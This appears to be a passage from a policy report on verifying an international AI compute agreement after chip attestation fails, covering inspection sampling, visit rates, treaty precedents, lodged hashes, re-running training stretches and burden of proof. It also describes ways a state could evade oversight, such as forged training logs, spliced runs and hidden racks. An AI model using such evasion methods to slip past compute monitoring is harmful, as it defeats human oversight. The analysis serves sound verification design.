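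A drill would expose ordinary failures that otherwise appear only in a crisis. At DigiCert, the only team with access to the list of affected certificates was not readily available. In Estonia, the update system had worked for small batches of cards but struggled with hundreds of thousands. A drill would also tempt technicians to take shortcuts, and inspectors could learn to spot them. Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* reports that the machines issuing Estonian ID cards generated the keys for more than 70,000 cards outside the chip, to avoid long queues. The manufacturer denied wrongdoing. A technician with 250 racks to finish might also generate keys on an outside computer, and whoever ran that computer could keep a copy of every new key.

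## Increasing on-site inspection to replace a failed layer

Until inspectors have re-enrolled the chips at a site, State B needs another way to learn what is happening there. The quickest is to send more inspectors more often. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists physical inspection as a measure states could deploy today, but describes it as labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. How far inspection can replace attestation depends on how many racks the inspectors check, how often they visit, and how many trained people the two states can find.

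### What a visit can recover

Inspectors who arrive on day 1 can count chips, look for tampering, read the power meters and copy whatever logs exist. They can compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants and as Baker and colleagues suggest for data centres. They can also question staff, which needs little preparation. None of this shows what a chip computed last week, and State A's own operators kept most of the logs.

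Even an on-site count of chips can be deceived. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with diverting servers containing restricted AI chips to China. According to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, the men set out thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors after the real servers had left. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, one of the men and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove and reattach serial-number stickers, while security cameras recorded them. One defendant pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The manufacturer's co-founder denies the charges, and the third man has not appeared in court.

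*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) draws on the case to recommend that inspectors check the people who receive them against a list sent in advance, since the indictment says one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. It also recommends examining the stickers for tampering and testing whether the machines work. As a stronger check, it suggests requesting a signed attestation from a powered-on chip, but this is useless once owners can extract the keys.

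An inspector could instead give the chip a large calculation with a random input and time the answer. A dummy could not produce an answer, and an ordinary computer would take far too long. The test shows that a working chip of the right class is in the rack, though not which one. That is nearly enough, because State A gains little by replacing a chip with an equally good one.

### How many racks to check

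Nobody needs to test all 10,000 racks. Suppose State A has falsified d of its N racks, and inspectors check n racks at random. Each falsified rack escapes with probability 1 − n/N, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. If β is the chance of missing them all that State B will accept, then

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

To keep the chance of missing the falsification to 5%, inspectors have to check about 296 of 10,000 racks if State A has falsified 100, and about 2,589 if it has falsified only ten. The formula slightly overstates how many racks they need to check, so the actual chance of a miss is a little under 5%.

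The right value of d depends on how much hidden computing the agreement can tolerate. The table shows how many racks of 72 chips could run unseen for 90 days without reaching each threshold.

| Threshold (operations) | Chips that stay below it for 90 days | Racks | Racks to check for a 5% chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | About 12,900 | 179 | 166 |
| 10^25 | About 1,300 | 18 | About 1,530 |
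| 10^24 | About 130 | 2 | About 7,760 |

If a team of two needs an hour per rack, which is a guess, ten teams could inspect the 166 racks in about two working days and the 1,530 in about 19. At the lowest threshold, inspectors would check most of the fleet, so sampling saves little work.

State A's best way to hide 5,000 missing chips is to empty about 70 whole racks, because inspectors would need to sample about 420 racks to catch it. If it instead took one chip from each of 5,000 racks, inspectors who tested every chip in half a dozen racks would very probably notice.

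These figures hold only if inspectors always recognise a falsified rack. If they recognise only half of the falsified racks they examine, they need to check about twice as many racks, and if they only read stickers, no sample is large enough. The racks also have to stay in place. If a team inspects one site a day, State A has time to truck working racks to the next site, so the racks have to be sealed before inspections begin.

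Avellar and Grunewald propose a cheaper check for exported chips. An authority picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy. By the formula, checking about 430 chips would be enough to reveal that 5,000 of 720,000 were missing. But the short deadline is meant to show that a chip is still in the right country, and State A's hidden site would probably be in State A, so chips from there could still reach the embassy in time. Under an AI agreement, inspectors would themselves have to take the chips from the racks.

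The same paper cites a study of 1,056 high-end NVIDIA chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate State A would replace about nine chips a day, compared with about 100 at the invented rate of 5%. About 3,800 chips would fail in 14 months, so State A could not plausibly blame 5,000 missing chips on breakdowns.

### How often to visit

A count shows where the chips are. To catch an undeclared training run, State B needs somebody in the building while it is under way. If visits to a site come at random, at an average rate of λ per day, the chance of at least one visit during a run of T days is

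1 − e^(−λT)

For a 95% chance of catching a 14-day run, λT has to be about 3. That means visiting each site every 4.7 days on average, or making eight to nine visits a day across State A's 40 sites. In 14 days, an average site could do about 2 × 10^25 operations. At that speed, a run just over the limit in the MIRI draft would take less than 16 hours, and a 95% chance of catching it would require more than 180 visits a day. It would make as much sense to station inspectors at the sites permanently.

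If inspectors came every fifth day, State A could pause its run for each visit, though this schedule would be easier to organise than random visits. With random visits, a site inspected this morning is as likely as any other to be inspected tomorrow. State B also can't skip the smaller sites to save effort. Scher and Thiergart warn that training methods that spread the work across many places could let sites of about 5,000 chips carry out a large run together.

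The formula also assumes that inspectors who are present will recognise the run. That is the weakest assumption, because an operator can stop a job in seconds while the inspectors are still at the gate. A power meter outside the operator's control would help by recording a sudden drop as they arrived. Inspectors can also compare what they find with the list of running jobs from day 0. If they still recognise only half of the runs in progress when they arrive, State B needs about 17 visits a day. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also cites a framework for AI audits whose top level combines short-notice visits with monitoring that can detect active deception. The framework describes that level as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

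Working power meters would sharply reduce the number of visits needed. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, a day of readings exposed at least 87% of disguised runs. If the real meters did as well, and their misses were independent of the inspectors', 2.7 visits a day would give a 95% combined chance of detection. If the meters caught only half of disguised runs, State B would need 6.6 visits a day.

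State B could also accept a lower chance of detection. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* applies an idea from cryptography to AI treaties. A state that wants to cheat secretly is easier to stop than an open attacker, because a single failed attempt exposes it. As with a concealed flaw, detection only has to be likely enough that the risk of exposure outweighs the gain from cheating. If a 50% chance is enough to deter State A, two visits a day will do. But State B has to guess what State A stands to gain, and a state that expects a decisive lead from one secret model may accept a very high risk of being caught.

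Shutting down the hardware would avoid the problem of recognising a run. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, if the technical body decides that its methods can't give enough assurance, owners must power off the hardware, with continual checks by inspectors or other approved means that it stays off.

### What past inspectorates managed

The INF Treaty of 1987 is the best documented precedent for a surge in inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy about 2,700 missiles and to let each other's inspectors watch. Under the treaty (Reagan Library, 1987), each side could inspect all of the other's declared bases and support sites between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect. Each side could then carry out 20 inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, a total of 185 over 13 years. According to the official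 history *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), American teams of ten had 60 days in the opening phase to cover 130 Soviet sites, while the Soviets had 31 American sites to cover.

United Nations inspectors in Iraq worked faster. They returned on 27 November 2002 after four years away. On 14 February 2003 their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that about 100 inspectors had carried out more than 400 unannounced inspections at more than 300 sites. They left in March, just before the American-led invasion.

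The table spreads each of these efforts at random over State A's 40 sites.

| Inspectorate | Visits per day | Chance of a visit during a 14-day run |
|---|---|---|
| New START, 18 a year | 0.05 | 2% |
| INF yearly quota, 20 a year at its highest | 0.05 | 2% |
| INF opening phase, 130 sites in 60 days | 2.2 | 53% |
| UN in Iraq, winter 2002–03 | About 5 | 83% |
| IAEA worldwide, about 3,000 field visits a year | About 8 | 94% |
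| State B's target | 8.6 | 95% |

Ordinary treaty quotas suit slow-moving weapons but would be nearly useless here. State B would use up New START's yearly inspection allowance in about two days. The surges come much closer to being enough, and the INF pace would reach about 94% if the power meters worked as well as they did in the simulations.

The staff would be harder to find. If each visit takes a ten-person team two days including travel, State B would need about 170 inspectors in the field at any time. Over 90 days that is about 15,400 person-days, compared with the roughly 14,000 that IAEA inspectors spend in the field worldwide in a year. The 84 two-person teams re-enrolling the chips would be additional, although their presence at a site would also count as a visit. Smaller teams would cut the total, but they would check fewer racks and be easier to mislead.

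The other model is permanent monitoring. The INF Treaty let each side keep up to 30 inspectors around the clock at the gate of one missile plant, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already require on-site inspectors at some private firms, since American meat plants may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present. Keeping two inspectors on duty at all hours takes about ten people, so State A's 40 sites would need about 400, more than twice as many as random visits. Permanent monitors could hold the seals, watch the loading docks and see any sudden shutdown. But the monitors at Votkinsk had an easier task, because missiles are much larger than AI chips.

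More visits to declared sites also leave hidden sites uninspected, so State B's intelligence services would still have to look for them. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early reliance on routine inspection of declared facilities helped Iraq conceal a nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s.

### Three inspections or seven

State B can calculate how many inspections each level of assurance requires, but it still has to decide how much assurance is enough. Disagreement over the same question helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that by early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven.

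Suppose, with invented numbers, that instruments recorded 100 doubtful tremors a year and ten of them were secret tests. Three visits to randomly chosen tremors would find at least one test about 27% of the time, and seven visits would do so about 53% of the time. Seven is clearly better, but neither number marks the line between a safe treaty and an unsafe one. The United States had asked for as many as 20 visits in earlier talks, and the science had not changed enough to explain the difference. Daley calls each figure a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, and both continued them for decades.

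Drafters of an AI agreement should therefore expect to bargain over β and λ as they would over any other concession, and they will do it better before a flaw is found. After a fleet-wide flaw, opponents of the agreement in State B can present every remaining way to cheat as proof that there are too few visits, while opponents in State A can call any increase a licence to spy. If both legislatures approved a number years earlier, the two governments can defend it by citing that approval.

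### Secrecy and reciprocity

State A has good reasons to object to on-site inspections. According to Daley, besides whether the state is complying, inspectors in a data centre could learn how quickly the country can gather computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which buildings are used for national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its training. State A would have to admit inspectors just when its other safeguards had failed.

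The worry has a precedent in Iraq. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used a UN inspection commission to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security apparatus. The commission that replaced it made its inspectors UN employees, whereas many of the earlier inspectors had been on loan from governments. Baker and colleagues see the same trade-off for AI, where a state may trust a neutral inspectorate more readily, but it would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence. Their compromise is a national inspection office that hires citizens of third countries to do the interviews.

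Other protections concern what inspectors see and carry. During New START inspections, the host could cover warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their shape. A data-centre operator could likewise blank its screens and hide the cabling that inspectors do not need to examine. State B could bring two identical copies of each instrument and let State A choose one to keep and take apart. Cankaya suggests that the inspected state may also insist on teams of people from varied backgrounds, who would watch one another.

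Covers and blank screens protect secrets, but if they halve the chance that inspectors recognise a run, State B needs twice as many visits for the same assurance. Each extra visit gives inspectors another chance to learn something secret. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying restricts access, restricted access leaves doubt, and doubt leads to demands for more access. He proposes that the inspected side be allowed to check what the inspectors collected and kept. That would limit what they carry out on paper or disk, but not what they remember.

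Equal inspection rights do not produce equal burdens. Both sides had the same yearly quota under the INF Treaty, but the Soviet Union had four times as many sites, so Soviet inspectors could cover the American sites far more thoroughly. A quota per site would be fairer in an AI agreement. Reciprocity is harder when only State A's chips have the flaw, because only State B needs extra visits, yet State A will resent being the only one to open its buildings. Allowing State A a few extra visits in return would ease that resentment without burdening State B much. Making State B pay its own inspectors' travel and salaries would also discourage it from asking for more visits than it needs.

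### Provisions to settle beforehand

**Reserve quotas.** The agreement could give each state an ordinary allowance of one visit per site per year, plus a reserve that opens automatically when a layer's status falls. For a 14-day run, the reserve would be about 260 visits per 30 days, falling to about 80 if joint tests show that the meters perform as they did in simulation. The reserve should shrink as the repair proceeds, so that State B has half as many visits once half the sites have new keys. Unused visits should lapse so that State B cannot save them for an unrelated dispute.

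A standstill lasts 30 to 90 days, so both states need trained inspectors before day 0. President Reagan ordered the American agency for INF inspections to be created on 15 January 1988, and its first inspections took place in July. The UN commission for Iraq had almost three years to train people before it could use them. Most inspectors could have ordinary jobs at laboratories and chip makers and join an annual drill. Harahan records that the INF agency was initially estimated to need up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year, perhaps $330 million in today's money. Even its full cost would be about a tenth of what a 90-day shutdown would cost State A.

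Small practical obstacles can stop a surge in inspections. When Russia refused to readmit American inspectors in 2022, it complained that Western visa rules and flight bans kept its own inspectors from travelling. The INF Treaty named its points of entry, required the host to provide escorts, and gave inspectors rights in the countries hosting the missiles as well as in the two parties' own territory. An AI agreement would need similar consent from any country that hosts a party's data centres. It should also limit how long inspectors can be kept waiting between arriving at the gate and reaching the first rack, which matters more than the notice given before a flight. Extra visits will also turn up many innocent discrepancies, such as a misplaced chip or a faulty meter. Cankaya therefore wants an agreed series of steps that always ends in a finding of either technical error or malice.

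The reserve visits should end once the panel restores trust in the layer or the standstill runs out, whichever comes first. The ordinary visits should last as long as the agreement, with inspectors still opening a few racks at random after attestation works again. INF inspections stopped on 31 May 2001, according to the US government's International Information Programs, although the treaty had no time limit. When the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile more than a decade later, it had no right to inspect.

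## What past evidence still proves and who must prove the rest

Extra inspectors can tell State B what State A's chips are doing this week, but not what they did in the 14 months before day 0, when State A could have hidden a training run behind forged reports. Some of the evidence from those months is still reliable. The two states have to agree on how far to trust each kind of record, and on which of them bears the consequences where the records can't show what happened.

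### Sorting 14 months of records

A record's value now depends on whether State A could have faked it at the time or changed it since.

| Record | Could State A have faked it at the time? | Could State A have changed it since? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reports that State B received each day | Yes, with the chips' keys | No, State B has its own copies |
| Files State A kept, whose hashes State B received at the time | Yes, but only by inventing files that fit together | No |
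| Files State A kept without sending hashes | Yes | Yes |
| Power readings copied to State B at the time | Only by tampering with the meter or disguising the work | No |
| Power readings that only State A holds | Yes | Yes |
| Customers' bills and staff memories | Only with accomplices | Only with accomplices |

The 300 million signed reports now prove little on their own, but a report that shows something State A would have wanted to hide keeps most of its value, because State A had no reason to forge it. That holds only if nobody outside State A could have accessed the chip's key.

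If State B searches its archive for oddities and finds none, it has learned very little about whether any records were forged. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on the logs of small neural networks. The simulated cheats stopped training early and filled the rest of the log with their own earlier statistics plus a little noise. Three detection programs rated a fake log as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

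### Hashes and timestamps

A hash that State B received in March shows that State A has not altered the file since March. If State A also has to prove the date to a third party, it can get a trusted timestamp by sending the hash to an independent authority, which adds the time and signs both. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes such records for decisions on research funding, requires the timestamp to predate any dispute.

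Someone could steal a timestamping authority's signing key and use it to backdate records. One remedy is to publish the hashes where nobody can alter their date, as the American company Surety began doing in 1995 with a weekly notice in the *New York Times*. In an agreement between two states, the simplest witness to when a hash existed is the other state. Under the network-tap design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, both sides can record each hash's arrival time at practically the same moment, so neither depends on the other's clock.

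Lodging hashes requires sending very little data, because one hash can represent many files. State A hashes each file, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single value remains, called the Merkle root. For 720,000 files a day, State A would send State B one 32-byte root daily. To prove later that a certain file was among them, it would supply the file and 20 other hashes, which total about 640 bytes. The roots for the whole 14 months would fit in a single email. Since a hash function may turn out to have a flaw, State A should send two roots each day, computed with unrelated hash functions.

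Hashes do not show that a record was true when State A made it. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes a network in which strangers run AI models on each other's machines. A public log to which the operator can only add entries shows whether the operator has hidden or rewritten any, and separate audits test whether a machine did the work.

A hash also proves only that a record existed by the date the hash was lodged. State A could have prepared a convincing fake months earlier and lodged its hash on the right day. State B can prevent this by sending a random number at the start of each run and requiring State A to use it to set the model's starting values. Baker and colleagues point out that a result that depends on such a number cannot be older than the number.

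Even so, committing early makes lying harder. To lie in March, State A would have had to commit to a false story without knowing which power readings, customers' bills or former employees would turn up by the following year.

### Re-running part of the work

Inspectors can go further if State A saved copies of its unfinished models. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method in detail. They cut each training run into stretches of 50 steps and saved the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at both ends of each stretch. A checker then drew ten stretches at random and repeated each from its saved start. The error for a stretch is

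e = distance from the repeated end to the saved end ÷ distance from the start to the repeated end

The error is near zero if a stretch of training was done honestly, and 1 if someone skipped the training and saved the same weights at the start and end.

If a share s of the run is fake and the checker draws k stretches, the chance that all of them are genuine is at most (1 − s)^k. With ten draws, this limit is 35% when a tenth of the run is fake, 3% when three-tenths is, and 0.1% when half is. The measured rates were 31–49%, 2–4% and zero. To catch 95% of runs that are one-tenth fake, the checker needs 29 draws.

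The draws must come after State A has committed to its records. *OVIG* (2026), a similar scheme for paid training services, requires the provider to publish a hash of its saved states before it learns which stretches the auditors will check, so it cannot repair those states afterwards. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* picks its audits with a public random number that appears only after the deadline for filing records. Anyone can repeat the selection to confirm that nobody manipulated it.

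Several weaknesses would matter in a treaty:

- **Scale.** The models in *SciCheck* had at most 500,000 parameters, while the largest current models probably have hundreds of billions or more.
- **Inexact repetition.** Graphics chips do not always add numbers in the same order, so rounding differs slightly between runs. For image-recognition networks the checker had to tolerate errors of up to 0.84, and the re-runs still rejected 3% of honest runs. One fake got through because 35 of the 50 steps in the stretch that the checker drew were genuine. Better engineering may solve much of this, since Baker and colleagues report that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic systems.
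- **Cleverer forgeries.** Nguyen and colleagues tested one kind of fake. They cite earlier work showing that a forger can construct records that pass such checks for less computation than honest training takes.
- **Splicing.** A cheat can join pieces of different runs, and random draws will rarely land on the join. Baker and colleagues suggest cheap tests on every stretch, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the weights.

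Random starting values and a random order of training data are the best defences against forged runs, but both have to be in place before a run begins, so the states cannot add them after day 0. A preset data order also does not suit training in which the model generates its own data as it goes.

Re-running can catch a forged run, but State B mainly fears a run that State A never declared. State A's chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, had about 7.3 billion chip-hours in total over the 14 months. A secret run of 10^25 operations would take about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 0.04% of that total. To hide it, State A would have to attribute those hours to something else, so about the same share of its records would be false.

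If State A had lodged hashes for all its work, State B could pick pieces of that work at random, in proportion to their chip time, and repeat them. By the same formula, about 7,900 draws would give a 95% chance of hitting a false record. If each piece took 1,000 chip-hours to repeat, the checks would take 3,700 chips 90 days and cost about $16 million at $2 per chip-hour. The chips would have to be in a data centre that both states trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". State A could also account for hidden chip-hours by overstating how much computation its declared work needed or by saying that the chips were idle, so inspectors would have to examine the code and the power readings too.

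That is a feasible amount of work, but only if State A had kept the files. To protect privacy, State A could again store only the files that State B picks at random, in a monthly draw. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the number of picks is fixed and each becomes public as it happens, a cheater knows when the last pick has been made and can safely falsify the remaining files. Every file should therefore have the same small chance of selection, however many have already been picked.

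### Power readings, bills and witnesses

Without lodged files, State B has to rely on coarser evidence. Baker and colleagues describe "compute accounting", in which the verifier estimates how much computing a site could have done and subtracts what the declared work explains. The estimate is difficult because software achieves anywhere from below 1% to about 90% of a chip's rated speed. Even if the accounts for State A's fleet balanced to within 1%, the unexplained 1% would equal the output of the 100 hidden racks considered earlier, so an honest State A could produce excellent accounts and still not rule out a violation.

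Customers' bills can narrow the gap a little. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing cloud companies' billing records and their logs of which customer used which chips, to check limits on how much computing each customer may buy. These records would help State B because the customer also has a copy of each bill. If State A says that 1,000 chips worked for a foreign bank in May, the bank's accounts should show the charge. But work by State A's own laboratories has no outside customer, and a secret run would most probably happen there.

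Employees' memories are evidence that doesn't depend on any key. Baker and colleagues outline a procedure in which an employee checks the declarations about their own project on a computer that both sides supervise, with the screen hidden from both. State B takes a hash from that computer to confirm that the employee saw the same declarations State B received earlier. State B could repeat this for the whole 14 months, starting with people who have since left. However, State A could still restrict a secret run to a few loyal people, and rewards for tips invite false ones. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for tips that somebody can confirm independently.

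### How much confidence survives

An example with invented numbers shows what losing a layer does to confidence about the past. Before looking at any evidence, State B thinks there is a 5% chance that State A broke the agreement during the 14 months. Two layers were watching, and neither found anything wrong. Attestation would have caught 90% of violations, and power meters with ordinary inspections would have caught 60%. To keep the sum simple, suppose that neither layer ever raises a false alarm. The chance that State A cheated is then

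(0.05 × 0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.95) ≈ 0.2%

Without attestation, the factor 0.1 disappears and the result is about 2%. State B's starting opinion of State A makes a large difference:

| Starting chance of a violation | Both layers clean | Meters and inspections only |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 3.8% | 28.6% |

A trusting government and a suspicious one can therefore read the same archive and reach very different conclusions, without either making a mistake.

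The calculation assumes that the two layers miss violations independently. If attestation would catch every violation that the meters would catch, the meters add nothing while attestation works. In that case, the chance of a violation before day 0 was about 0.5%, higher than State B thought. State B may also have used the signed reports to interpret the meters, for instance to decide how much power a site's declared jobs should draw. If the meters catch only 30% of violations without the reports, the chance of a violation is about 3.6%.

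Attestation still provides some evidence about the period, because a state that cheated without knowing about the flaw would have faced a working system. Suppose State B thinks there is a 25% chance that State A, if it cheated, knew about the flaw. Attestation would then have caught 67.5% of violations, and the chance that State A cheated would be about 0.7%. Evidence of when each state learned of the flaw therefore helps to determine how much weight the old reports deserve.

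### "Not able to verify"

Under paragraph 19 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153), the agency's Board may report a state to the UN Security Council without showing that any nuclear material is missing. East Germany's version (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1972) lets the Board do this if inspectors are "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. VCDNP (2022), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, explains that the rule exists because definitive proof of diversion would probably be hard to obtain.

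The rule allows the Board to act but does not require it to. The Board must take account of how much assurance the inspections did provide and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. A separate article lets the Board demand urgent action from the state, even during a formal dispute.

States also know in advance what records they must keep. INFCIRC/153, as reprinted by Hungary's nuclear regulator, HAEA, requires each state to run an accounting system for all its nuclear material that the IAEA can check. If the accounts later fail to add up, the state has broken a duty that it understood. Baker and colleagues note that an AI agreement could treat refusal to cooperate in a similar way, either as a sign of a violation or as a violation in itself.

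However, if an AI agreement copied paragraph 19 word for word, both states would meet its condition on day 0, because neither could verify the other's last 14 months, even if neither had done anything wrong. The AI version should therefore apply only when a state fails to supply evidence that it had a duty to keep and could have kept.

### Iraq after 1991

Iraq's experience shows what can happen when a state has to prove that something no longer exists. After the Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and to have them destroyed under UN supervision. Economic sanctions would continue until it complied. In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed many of the weapons without inspectors present and kept few reliable records. It told the UN the following year.

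Inspectors then had to reconstruct the destruction from fragments, interviews and whatever documents Iraq produced. They had good reason to be suspicious, because until 1995 Iraq had denied ever having an offensive biological weapons programme. In January 2003, some totals still did not match. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it all in 1991, but Blix, the chief inspector, told the Security Council that he had seen no convincing evidence of this. An Iraqi air force document also suggested that the country had used about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared.

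In February, Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the Security Council that Iraq had not verifiably accounted for even a teaspoonful of anthrax, and he presented this as part of the case that Iraq was still armed. Days later, Blix warned the Council not to assume that the missing weapons existed. The United States and its allies invaded in March.

The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. American troops later found about 5,000 old chemical munitions from before 1991, many of them corroded, but they found no active programme. Iraqi scientists told investigators that they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and had been afraid to admit it.

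Iraq's missing records misled people because Iraq would have lacked them whether it had hidden its weapons or destroyed them in secret. A gap is informative only if an honest state would have been able to fill it. In the example above, the chance of a violation was 2%. If 80% of honest states and 95% of cheating states would lack a certain file, its absence raises that chance only to about 2.4%. If the agreement had required the file, so that only 2% of honest states would have lost it while half of cheating states could not produce it, its absence raises the chance to about 34%. These shares are invented, but they show why the agreement should list the records states must keep before anything goes wrong.

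### Breath tests after bad calibrations

Courts have had to decide how much old readings prove after an instrument is discredited. New Jersey police use a machine called the Alcotest to measure alcohol in drivers' breath. State procedure required technicians calibrating a machine to check the temperature of a test solution with a thermometer traceable to national standards. In 2016 prosecutors charged a state police sergeant with skipping this check on machines in five counties, where 20,667 people had taken the test.

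New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the state had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the machines were reliable without the check. The state argued that other steps in the procedure made the error harmless, but the court was not persuaded. It declared the results inadmissible without requiring anyone to show that a particular reading was wrong. Prosecutors could still rely on other evidence, such as what the arresting officer saw, so drivers did not automatically win their cases.

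Massachusetts courts became stricter after they learned of concealment. In 2017 a judge found that the state's testing office had lacked written calibration procedures for about two years. He presumed that results from that period were unreliable, but prosecutors could still try to show that an individual machine had worked. The courts then learned that the office had withheld hundreds of records of failed calibrations from defence lawyers. They eventually excluded almost eight years of results, from June 2011 to April 2019. In 2023 the state's highest court allowed about 27,000 people to seek to reopen their cases and presumed government misconduct in each one.

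The comparison with AI is imperfect because the police wanted to use the breath machines' readings to prove guilt, while State A wants to use its chips' reports to prove innocence. But the police controlled the machines and State A controls its chips, so it is fair for each to lose the benefit of the readings. If State A's reports no longer count in its favour, that does not prove it cheated, just as excluding a driver's test result does not prove the driver was sober.

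### Three rules for the unproved past

An agreement could settle the status of the 14 months in one of three ways.

| Rule | If State A was honest | If State A cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Past findings stand unless somebody rebuts them | Neither state loses anything | State B goes on relying on a false record |
| Past findings lapse to "unknown" | State A loses credit for real restraint | State A escapes a finding, but State B no longer relies on the record |
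| State A must prove compliance afresh | State A may face penalties for something it did not do | State B gains, unless State A can forge the new proof |

If past findings stand, State B bears the risk that they are wrong, and it would have to rebut them with evidence that is mostly inside State A. This rule suits an ordinary fault, where one seal fails and the others are sound, but not a flaw that removes the basis for the findings.

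If State A had to provide fresh proof of compliance, it could be punished despite being honest, because such proof may be impossible. At a 2.1% chance of a violation, penalising State A would be wrong about 98 times in 100, and would make sense only if missing a violation were about 47 times as harmful as punishing an innocent state. At the 28.6% that a very suspicious government would calculate, missing a violation would need to be only 2.5 times as harmful. States would therefore be most tempted to use the rule when they trusted each other least, which is also when an error would be most likely to end the agreement. The rule would also discourage states from disclosing flaws in their own chips, because they would then have to prove their innocence. In the invented example both states have the flaw, so State B would have to prove its innocence too.

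"Unknown" is the best default for findings that rested on signatures alone. It has a real drawback, because a state that cheated carefully may keep its secret model and face no accusation. The model loses some of its value over time. If algorithms improve at the slower end of the estimates Barnett cites, State B could match a 14-month-old model trained with 10^25 operations using about 2.8 × 10^24 operations today, although State A may already have used the model to speed up its own research.

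The default needs some exceptions, which the parties could write roughly as follows:

1. Where another layer independently supported a past finding, it stands at the lower level of confidence that this layer alone provides.
2. "Unknown" is not evidence of a violation and cannot justify a penalty. It can justify extra checks and work on a new baseline.
3. Within 30 days of the notice, each state hands over the records on an agreed list, such as saved models, power readings and bills. It does not have to prove its innocence beyond that.
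4. If a state cannot produce a listed record, the commission may draw an unfavourable conclusion on the point that the record would have settled. Losses that the state reported when they happened do not count against it.
5. If a state knew of the flaw and concealed it, past findings in its favour lapse, and it must prove its compliance from the date when it knew.

The last exception follows the Massachusetts courts. It is harsh, but the state can avoid it by reporting the flaw. Its weakness is that it depends on when the state learned of the flaw. A state caught concealing one will say it found out only recently, and the other side will rarely be able to prove otherwise. The agreement could presume that the state knew from the beginning of the 14 months, unless its own files, with hashes lodged at the time, show that it found out later.

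## Investigating the past to establish a new baseline

If the commission marks the 14 months as unknown, the two states still need a new baseline. They can count the chips State A has now, but State B will also want to know whether State A still has anything from those months that it never declared, such as a secret model or a building full of chips. Nuclear inspectors call this a question of completeness, because a state can describe every item on its list correctly and still leave things out.

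### Making the books balance

Inspectors cannot search a whole country, so they test completeness largely by arithmetic. Take a uranium enrichment plant. Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, the form that bombs need. The plant splits it into a small amount of product with more uranium-235 and a large amount of waste with less. Leaving aside what stays in the pipes,

uranium-235 in product = uranium-235 in feed − uranium-235 in waste

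Inspectors work out the right-hand side from measurements and the plant's records. If it exceeds the product the state has declared, the state may be hiding the difference. They also consult records the plant kept for other purposes, such as electricity use and shipping papers, because a false history has to agree with all of them. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, thinks that people who knew a plant intimately could still invent a consistent history, though not easily, and could alter computer files without leaving a trace.

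No balance closes exactly, because every measurement has some error. A common rule is to accept a gap of up to two standard deviations, a range that covers about 95% of honest results. The size of the error therefore matters as much as the size of the gap, since a plant that measured carelessly could hide more.

### South Africa, 1991–93

South Africa had built six nuclear weapons by 1989. It took them apart in secret, joined the NPT in July 1991, and that October gave the IAEA a list of all its nuclear material. The agency's member states asked it to check that the list was complete. All the highly enriched uranium had come from one pilot plant, which began operating in stages in 1974 and closed in 1990, so inspectors had to reconstruct about 15 years of production.

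South Africa first offered the pilot plant's operating records, which the inspectors judged insufficient. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), it then opened the accounts of both its enrichment plants, data on electricity use since 1980, the history of uranium flows and imports, and the losses managers had calculated for financial control. Safeguards rules required states to keep records for only five years, but many of these records happened to survive from the mid-1970s. South Africa withheld the shipping papers for some imports to protect its suppliers.

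The inspectors' accounts did not balance at either plant. The agency did not publish the size of the gaps. In *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, Cochran (1994) inferred from remarks by South African officials that the gap at the pilot plant was 88 to 105 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about two bombs.

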